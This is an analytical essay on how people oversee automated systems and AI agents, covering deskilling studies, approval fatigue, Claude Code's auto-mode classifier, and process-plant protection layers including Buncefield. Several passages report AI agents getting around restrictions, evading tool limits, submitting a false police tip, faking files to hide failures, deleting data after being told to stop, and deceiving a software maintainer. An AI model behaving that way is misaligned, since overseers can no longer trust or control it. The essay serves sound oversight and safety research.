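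A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
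|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The less experienced doctors might have lost some skill by using the software and gained as much from ordinary practice, since their first and third phases were about 17 months apart on average. However, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

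The result for experienced doctors is the better comparison with Poland, but its confidence interval still allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies also counted different things, adenomas in one and larger polyps in the other, so it remains unclear whether a few months of AI assistance reduces experienced doctors' skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even reported a benefit for beginners. They compared the later, independent work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those trained with such software than among those trained conventionally.

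Neither result transfers directly to a control room. A doctor with detection software still steers the camera, inspects the bowel and removes the polyps, and so keeps practising most of the job, while the night operator at the reactor gets almost no practice at running the plant. If Bainbridge's argument is right, the operator should lose more skill than the doctor, but the colonoscopy studies cannot test that.

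### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that prolonged supervision of AI wears down the attention, critical judgement and expertise that supervision needs.

The person who supervises an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. Proper supervision means following the agent's plan, its written reasoning, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them and the results. These appear faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programmers became mentally distant from the code they had to review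 and found even simple faults hard to fix.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a mechanism that Bainbridge's boilers and aircraft did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may count an approval as a sign that the agent did well. Suppose a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer trains the agent on that approval, the agent learns to produce smooth, confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next supervisor has even less reason to look closely, approves more readily, and provides worse training data. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers reward approval instead of work that someone has actually checked and found correct.

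This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They ran no trial, and much of the research they cite concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than people who supervise it. There is good evidence that automation makes people worse supervisors, but weaker evidence that the damage comes from supervising rather than from no longer doing the work. A company would need different remedies for the two causes: rest and rotation for tired supervisors, and hands-on practice for those who have lost their skills.

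Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They also cite self-reports of fading attention and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The difference between results and actions is important, but neither the self-reports nor the essay study measures how well people supervise agents. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support.

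Better tools would not solve the whole problem, because they do nothing about a ten-hour session or a supervisor who lacks the expertise. Others argue that clearer explanations and fuller logs would be enough, since supervisors could then see what an agent is doing, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. But an explanation helps only if a person reads it critically, and tired people don't. The explanation can also be wrong, or the reader may accept it before forming a view. Woods mentions research in which AI explanations did not improve the joint performance of the AI and the people working with it.

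The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably make AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this yet, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that if developers pursue that goal by training on human ratings, the result depends on the quality of the raters, and someone too tired to supervise an agent is also too tired to rate it well. This reply is convincing for training that depends on human ratings, but less so for methods that use computer-checked results or ratings from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving towards AI ratings, which they see as another reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the systems.

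### How late people find out

Supervisors at least know there is something to supervise, but in several incidents in 2026, an AI system did something its developer had not intended and nobody noticed for weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world effects.

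Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts one case involving the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

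Those 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating, so its staff may have found the tip earlier. Still, someone else's spam filter prevented the harm, not a person. A more convincing false tip could have taken up detectives' time for most of the summer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search for such cases can miss one. Anthropic had tested its models' hacking skills after telling them they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error connected the models to the real internet, and in four incidents they broke into other organisations' systems. An AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models did, identified three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts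 to share with the outside evaluator METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute, day and night, would need more than 900 years to read the whole collection and 17 to read the selection. This work requires automation, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system fails applies here too. In August, the people who noticed were looking through the records for another reason.

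### What helps

Designers can make failures obvious. Bainbridge thought "graceful degradation" a poor aim for automation that a person has to monitor, because a gradual failure is hard to see. Systems that degrade gracefully, which people often praise, keep working a little worse as parts of them fail. The reactor's controller should hold the temperature but also raise an alarm when doing so takes far more cooling than usual.

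AI agents often do the opposite. Anthropic called most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. The workaround looks like success to a supervisor who sees only finished tasks. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by making up files or replacing sources they could not reach. An agent that stops and reports the obstacle finishes fewer tasks but is much easier to supervise. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make Claude less likely to work around restrictions.

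Better displays can shorten the time a person needs to understand the situation. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what a flight crew should be able to learn from an aircraft's automation. The same list works for the refund agents in the earlier example:

| What the display should show | Example for agents that issue refunds |
|---|---|
| What the automation is doing | Processing claims for damaged goods |
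| Its current target | Clear all claims by 5 p.m. |
| What limits it | It cannot open customers' photographs |
| Whether it is near a boundary | It has used 85% of today's refund budget |
| Whether its data are valid | The delivery records are two days old |
| Whether the result is reasonable | Refunds are at four times the usual rate |
| How to intervene | A pause button that leaves open claims untouched |

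Bainbridge added that operators should not have to switch between screens to find the information for one decision, and that a screen that is ideal for normal running can hide an abnormal state. If a person must check individual decisions, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. For AI agents, this could mean giving up some of the speed that companies bought them for. Bainbridge also suspected that a display could be too good, because people remember information better when they have to think about it.

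Operators need practice, which no display can replace. Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people who supervise AI should regularly do the underlying work without it. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

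Where operators can't practise on the real process, they need a simulator. A crude one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but not the rapid responses that give operators more time in an emergency. Still pictures of a control panel can teach operators to recognise some faults, though not those that show up only as a change over time. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general strategies and on solving problems with the information at hand. She thought it made little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

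Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if someone artificially raised its failure rate. A company could reduce that risk by telling reviewers about the practice and revealing the planted errors right after each review.

Training operators to take over costs money. Bainbridge observed that operators who handle alarms every day get practice on the job. The most reliable systems hardly ever need a person, so they may require the most spending on training, even though that spending is hardest to justify for them.

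## Approving actions one at a time

An approval gate makes a system wait for a person who works more slowly than it does. When an AI agent issues a command to delete a database, the software around it holds the command until someone approves or rejects it, so a slow answer delays the work but doesn't lose the data.

Programmers who use AI agents get such approval requests all day. For example, an agent repairing a website may need to install a package. The software pauses the agent and shows the programmer the command, perhaps with a short description. If the programmer approves, the command runs. If not, the agent receives the refusal as a message and either tries another approach or stops.

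The software has to block each action until a person approves it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. She had given it an instruction, but nothing prevented it from acting without her approval. The agent also has to ask before it acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking only after an irreversible action as notification rather than control.

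### Why people learn to approve

Suppose a programmer answers 100 prompts a day, one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds. Over ten working days, the programmer would spend more than eight hours reading to catch one dangerous command. Approving everything unread would be faster, correct for 999 prompts out of 1,000, and harmless on nine days out of ten.

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's attention when most requests are harmless. Operators watching a quiet display lose attention in a similar way, but a reviewer keeps clicking, so the records show a human decision for every action.

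Even an attentive user may learn little from a prompt that shows a command but not its effect. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files (a few reports involve both).

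Many people end up turning off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had written a standing rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off altogether. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If software offers to "always allow" a command after several approvals, a user may create a permanent rule only because they were tired that afternoon.

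Reviewing code carefully and knowing about the dangers don't seem to stop developers from approving an agent's actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the rest. That difference could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

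Adding prompts can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that a gate should limit how often it requests approval, partly because an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests. Suppose ten of a day's actions are dangerous, and eight of those are among the 20 that look most suspicious. A reviewer who sees only those 20 and catches 60% of the dangerous ones stops about five. If the gate sends 200 actions, including all ten dangerous ones, and the tired reviewer catches only 10% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer stops one.

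### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic measured how often people catch a dangerous permission prompt. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

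The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic gave the same commands to *auto mode*, in which a classifier (a separate AI model) decides whether a command may run. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may reflect which testers reached 50 prompts rather than fatigue, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

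Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 937 dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the tester would have added six.

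The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% (about 6) of the 116 it missed. They would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise.

The company was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its plans. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. They may also have assumed, correctly, that a study would not let them do any damage. But knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, so it is unclear which way the setting biased the result.

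The test also covered only one kind of danger, a clearly harmful command that appeared without warning. A classifier that checks each command against the user's request should catch these fairly easily. The comparison also doesn't count false alarms, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a programmer would catch a threat to their own project. But even if a personal stake tripled the testers' rate to about 41%, they would catch less than half of what the classifier caught. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who has often warned about the security of programming agents, accepted the main conclusion. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he wrote that confirmation fatigue is real, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation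 of its defences against attackers.

### When people do better

People did much better in Yan's experiment, the closest independent comparison. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the request.

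The task was in several ways easier than the one Anthropic set. More than a third of the requests were out of bounds, so participants had a reason to keep reading. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. Participants also needed no technical knowledge to decide whether they wanted a lounge pass, whereas even a programmer may not understand a shell command.

In a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, no better than people who saw everything, even though most of the prompts they saw deserved a refusal. Filtering may help more when someone is on their hundredth prompt, because a day with only 18 actions causes little fatigue for it to reduce.

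A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about actions that went too far, they approved two-thirds of them. Setting rules does little good if most of them put off the decision. After statistical adjustment, this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action. Yan assigned some of this group separately, after the initial randomised recruitment, which weakens the comparison a little.

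### What happens in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions gives better evidence about harm. The company used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

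This comparison is observational because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the riskiest work may be concentrated in the manual sessions.

The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety software flags one in 300 manual sessions but one in 100 automatic ones. Out of 30,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 100 manual sessions, about six of them with serious harm, and 300 automatic sessions, about seven of them with serious harm. Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall, despite its lower percentage. Nothing suggests that the software flags sessions so unevenly, but it can't be ruled out from the published figures.

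### How the classifier decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because programmers can review and undo those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The check has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, it blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. In the second stage, the classifier reasons step by step about the blocked actions, which reduced that figure to 0.4%.

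The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve a command, and the contents so that instructions hidden on a web page don't reach the classifier.

When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead.

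This arrangement puts the person in charge when the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier blocks. Unlike the testers, a person who knows that the classifier has just refused three commands has good reason to read the next one. But the person is never asked about a dangerous action that the classifier lets through.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards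 for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Independent researchers found that auto mode let through a much higher share of unauthorised actions in harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old job when similar jobs belonged to other people. Of 142 actions that affected something the user had not authorised, auto mode let through 115, or 81%. In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. The classifier checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and still allowed 70% of them. Ji and colleagues say their figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The results do show that a classifier can't make up for an unclear request.

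People and classifiers can also both approve a harmful command because it looks routine. Willison asked how any version of auto mode could stop a routine-looking command that runs a malicious package. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Shall We Approve?*, hiding the harm inside ordinary project tools. The same "clean" command could delete temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without any approval and in 62.7% with auto mode, though the researchers used another company's model as the classifier.

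Their own system runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changes. An AI model then judges the recorded effects, and the system either keeps the result or discards it. Harm fell to 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and the system blocked only 1% of otherwise identical harmless ones. It can't undo effects outside the copy, such as a message sent to an outside server, so the researchers cut off network access. A human reviewer would probably also judge better after seeing the effect, such as "this deletes 214 source files", than after seeing the command alone.

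More effort doesn't always help if people look at the wrong evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests on an agent's work and inspected its output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others.

### A reviewer who said no

A human reviewer stopped a harmful code change in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several AI models, which had internet access and ran without some of their developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent went beyond its task, submitted harmful code to a public software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

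The maintainer was in a very different position from Anthropic's testers. The maintainer was responsible for a real project and was reviewing a single proposal from a stranger, while the testers were answering many prompts from a helpful assistant. Refusing the code also had no downside for the maintainer, but a tester who refused a command might delay their own work.

We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers catch such code. AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its own staff learned of the activity from a general security alert about unusual data transfers and ended all the test runs within an hour. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block such actions during a test.

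### Reviewing the plan

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how much more danger they catch, because they also reject plans that are clumsy or not to their taste.

People reviewing a plan can rely on their knowledge of what they want done. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, the most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers also draft plans with their agents to make sure the agents have understood the task.

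A plan also shows the combined effect of the steps. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old working copies of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those matching a pattern and tried to delete them. Listing them was harmless, and the deletion looked like what the user had asked for. A plan that said "delete all matching branches on the shared server" would have shown the user that colleagues' work was at risk.

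Rejecting a plan is also clearer than rejecting a single command, because the agent may reach the same result with a different command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software let people say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach.

However, the experimental evidence for plan review is mixed. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and planning a trip. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, and some could correct each step as the assistant carried it out.

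Many participants trusted plans that sounded plausible but were flawed. One plan combined two payments into a single step, and the assistant then made only one of them. Nobody got the right result when they couldn't edit the plan, and only 10% to 13% did when they could. Editing also made good plans worse. In the three tasks where the original plan scored a perfect 5 for quality, the average after editing was between 4.3 and 4.8.

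In one travel task, the plan was sound, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan would not have caught this error, because the assistant chose the itinerary later. At most 6% of participants got the right result when the assistant worked by itself, compared with 22% to 23% when they could correct individual steps.

People therefore still need to check some individual steps, but far fewer than all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review alongside the ability to redirect an agent mid-task and warnings about irreversible actions. In the survey of developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

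Software could also hold the agent to the plan the programmer approved. If the plan names twelve branches to delete, the software can allow those twelve deletions and stop the agent when it tries to delete a thirteenth. The programmer then answers one question about the plan and one about the extra branch, instead of thirteen questions that all look the same.

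## How process plants divide protection between operators and automatic trips

A programmer who approves an AI agent's commands may be the last safeguard before a bad command runs. Chemical plant engineers try not to put anyone in that position. They place several safeguards one behind another, including the operator, and estimate how often each will fail.

### The layers and their arithmetic

Suppose a chemical reactor gives off heat and normally runs at a pressure of 5 bar. If its cooling fails, the pressure rises until the vessel bursts. The safeguards might act in this order:

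| Safeguard | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | The vessel holds little material and withstands 10 bar | No action needed |
| Ordinary control | A computer adjusts the cooling to hold the pressure at 5 bar | Continuously |
| Alarm and operator | The operator starts a spare cooling pump | 6 bar |
| Automatic trip | A separate sensor and valve cut off the feed, which stops the reaction | 7 bar |
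| Relief valve | A spring gives way and lets gas out to a flare | 9 bar |
| Emergency response | Crews clear the area and fight any fire | After a release |

Design comes first because it can eliminate a hazard. Bridges and colleagues give the example of storage spheres built to withstand 1.95 megapascals and fed by a column that can't exceed 1.75. The operator comes before the automatic trip because a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown.

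A safeguard counts as a *protection layer* only if it can prevent the accident by itself, independently of the others. Its *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. Analysts multiply these chances together:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Process plants use a method called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) describes it as a simplified method that estimates risk to the nearest power of ten.

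Say the reactor's cooling pump fails once in ten years, and the company accepts a burst vessel no more than once in 100,000 years. With illustrative figures for the layers, the calculation looks like this:

| | With the operator | Without the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pump failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PFD of alarm and operator | 0.1 | not counted |
| PFD of automatic trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PFD of relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
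| Burst vessels per year | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| One burst vessel in | 100,000 years | 10,000 years |

Ordinary control doesn't count as protection against the vessel bursting here, because it can't add cooling when the pump has failed. Emergency response doesn't count either, because it limits the harm only after the vessel has burst.

If analysts didn't count on the operator, the company would need a trip that fails once in 100 demands instead of once in ten. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* (2013) points out that the more credit analysts give the operator, the less reliable a trip the plant has to buy. If the operator actually fails half the time, the plant with the cheaper trip can expect a burst vessel every 20,000 years, five times as often as the company accepts.

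### Why an operator counts for 0.1

Analysts usually credit a trained operator with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, or at least nine correct responses in ten, and don't go lower however good the operator is. Bridges and Clark expect about 0.05 when training, procedures, workload and displays are all as good as they can be, but they round it up to 0.1. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* calculates that the hardware alone contributes 0.045 with an ordinary control system and 0.024 with safety-rated parts, so even a perfect operator could not reach 0.01.

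Bridges and colleagues have a formula for checking whether a particular response qualifies for the 0.1. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, about the lowest a person can achieve. For an alarm that rarely sounds, the analyst multiplies this by roughly (250/*n*)^0.6, where *n* is the number of times a year that each operator practises the response or carries it out for real. With one practice a year, the factor is about 27 and the error rate is 0.022. High stress doubles the rate, and the slight fatigue normal in the industry doubles it again, to about 0.09, which just passes. With one practice every five years, the rate would be 0.23, and the plant could claim no credit for the response.

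Drills are a more direct check, but a few drills prove little. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills, with ten each for several of the alarms. Even if operators pass all ten, they could still fail up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 98 drills lowers that limit to 3%, provided the alarms and operators are similar enough to pool, as the three companies believed. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the error rate seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event. Doubling 3% gives 6%, and adding the hardware's 4.5% brings the total to about 10%, or 0.1. The agreement is partly luck, because the drills left out the time it takes to notice an alarm.

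A plant can claim the 0.1 only if the alarm and the response don't depend on any part whose failure would also disable another layer. If the plant counts its control computer as a layer, for instance, it normally can't also count an alarm that the same computer displays. The response must also be specific and written down. Everyone who might be on shift, including people covering for illness or holidays, has to train on it and practise it about once a year. The company keeps the results, and someone audits them, typically after the first year and then every five years.

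The alarm system matters as much as the person. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* recommends assuming a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 0.5 for the operator's response if nobody has shown that the alarm system performs well, and sometimes giving the response no credit at all. The flood of alarms at Milford Haven would have ruled out any claim to a PFD of 0.1. On this view, an operator's response to an alarm should never be the last defence against serious harm.

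By the same measure, the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts had a probability of failure on demand of 0.86, and the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment had one of 0.40. A plant would not give either group any credit for reducing risk. But nobody had drilled these people or given them a written response to a specific warning, so the gap between them and plant operators may be due more to how companies set up approvals than to the people who give them.

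### When the operator caused the problem

Analysts don't count an operator as a safeguard against that operator's own mistake. Suppose an operator misreads a label and sends liquid to tank B, which is nearly full. When tank B's high-level alarm sounds, the operator, still sure that the liquid is going to tank A, concludes that the alarm is faulty. Bridges and colleagues explain that whatever caused the first error, such as fatigue, distraction or a bad instruction, is probably still there when the alarm sounds.

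Bridges and Clark go further and exclude the whole workgroup, including supervisors, because people who work together soon come to trust one another. Even operators and maintenance staff are usually too close to count as separate. A second group counts only if it shares no staff with the first, has a reason to look for mistakes, and has records showing that it checks independently. They allow exceptions, for example when the second action happens elsewhere or much later, or when the alarm repeats often enough for the operator to think again in time.

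The usual way of supervising AI agents fits this rule poorly, because the same person writes the request and approves the commands. A programmer who asks an agent to "clean up old branches", forgetting that colleagues use some of them, will probably approve the deletion for the same reason. The approval may still catch the agent's mistakes, but it offers little protection against a mistake in the request.

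Plants often use hardware to guard against accidents that would start with a human error. Bridges and colleagues list a "captive key", which costs $500 to $1,000 and has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. A worker can remove the key from one valve only when that valve is in the safe position, and the key then unlocks the next valve. A swing elbow, a piece of pipe that can connect to only one line at a time, has a PFD of 0.001. Neither device depends on anyone's attention, though someone could still copy a key. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to withhold the password to the live database.

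### Buncefield

Automatic layers fail too. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, with petrol. The tank had a gauge to show the petrol level in the control room and trigger three alarms as the level rose. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was meant to back up the operator by closing the pipeline valves automatically.

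The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, describes how both the gauge and the switch failed. The gauge stuck at 03:05 while the tank was still filling, so none of the three alarms sounded. The switch didn't work either, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from the roof, forming a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one, and the fire lasted five days.

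The supervisors had two and a half hours, far more than any time budget would require, but they received no warning. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauging system could raise an alarm when a level failed to move as expected, but apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912.

The switch had a test lever. Raising it simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. After the test, a technician had to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it there, because it could also drop to a lower position that disabled the switch. Staff at Motherwell, the contractor that installed the switch, seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. A technician could therefore test the switch successfully and then disable it by letting the lever drop too far.

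The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it and letting it settle again. They didn't log every failure, and the operations manager didn't know how many there had been. An analyst who had assumed one gauge failure in ten years would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 500.

The layers weren't independent either. Motherwell supplied and installed the switch and also maintained the gauge. The Competent Authority found that the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, so each made the depot more dependent on the other. Supervisors also used the alarms to decide when to stop filling, so a protection layer had become part of ordinary control.

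A shared weakness makes an alarm and a trip much more likely to fail together. If each fails once in ten demands, the formula predicts that both will fail once in 100. But if half of each layer's failures come from a single maintenance mistake that disables both, they will fail together about once in 20.

Auditors missed the problem because they checked that the depot had safety systems but not whether the systems worked. The contractor had scored well in a recent evaluation, but IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, notes that the evaluation looked at whether staff wore the right protective equipment. Five companies were later convicted, with almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

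### Management of change

The depot had fitted the switch on Tank 912 in July 2004 to replace one that no longer worked. The depot's safety report required a formal review before anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out.

Engineers call this kind of review *management of change*. It became standard in the chemical industry after an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in June 1974. The company had removed a cracked reactor from a chain of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without a proper engineering assessment. The pipe gave way about two months later.

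Under management of change, engineers assess how a modification will affect the plant, and which procedures will have to change, before they make it. The Competent Authority gives testing as an example. At Buncefield, reviewing how to test the new switch would have given engineers a chance to find out what the padlock was for.

Some changes are never reviewed because nobody decides to make them. The amount of fuel passing through the depot had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and the supervisors' workload had grown with it. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline to Tank 912 rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

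A controller that learns creates this difficulty constantly. It may adjust its behaviour every few minutes, too often for a committee to review each adjustment. Engineers can instead review the limits around the controller and keep those fixed.

### Fixed limits around a controller that learns

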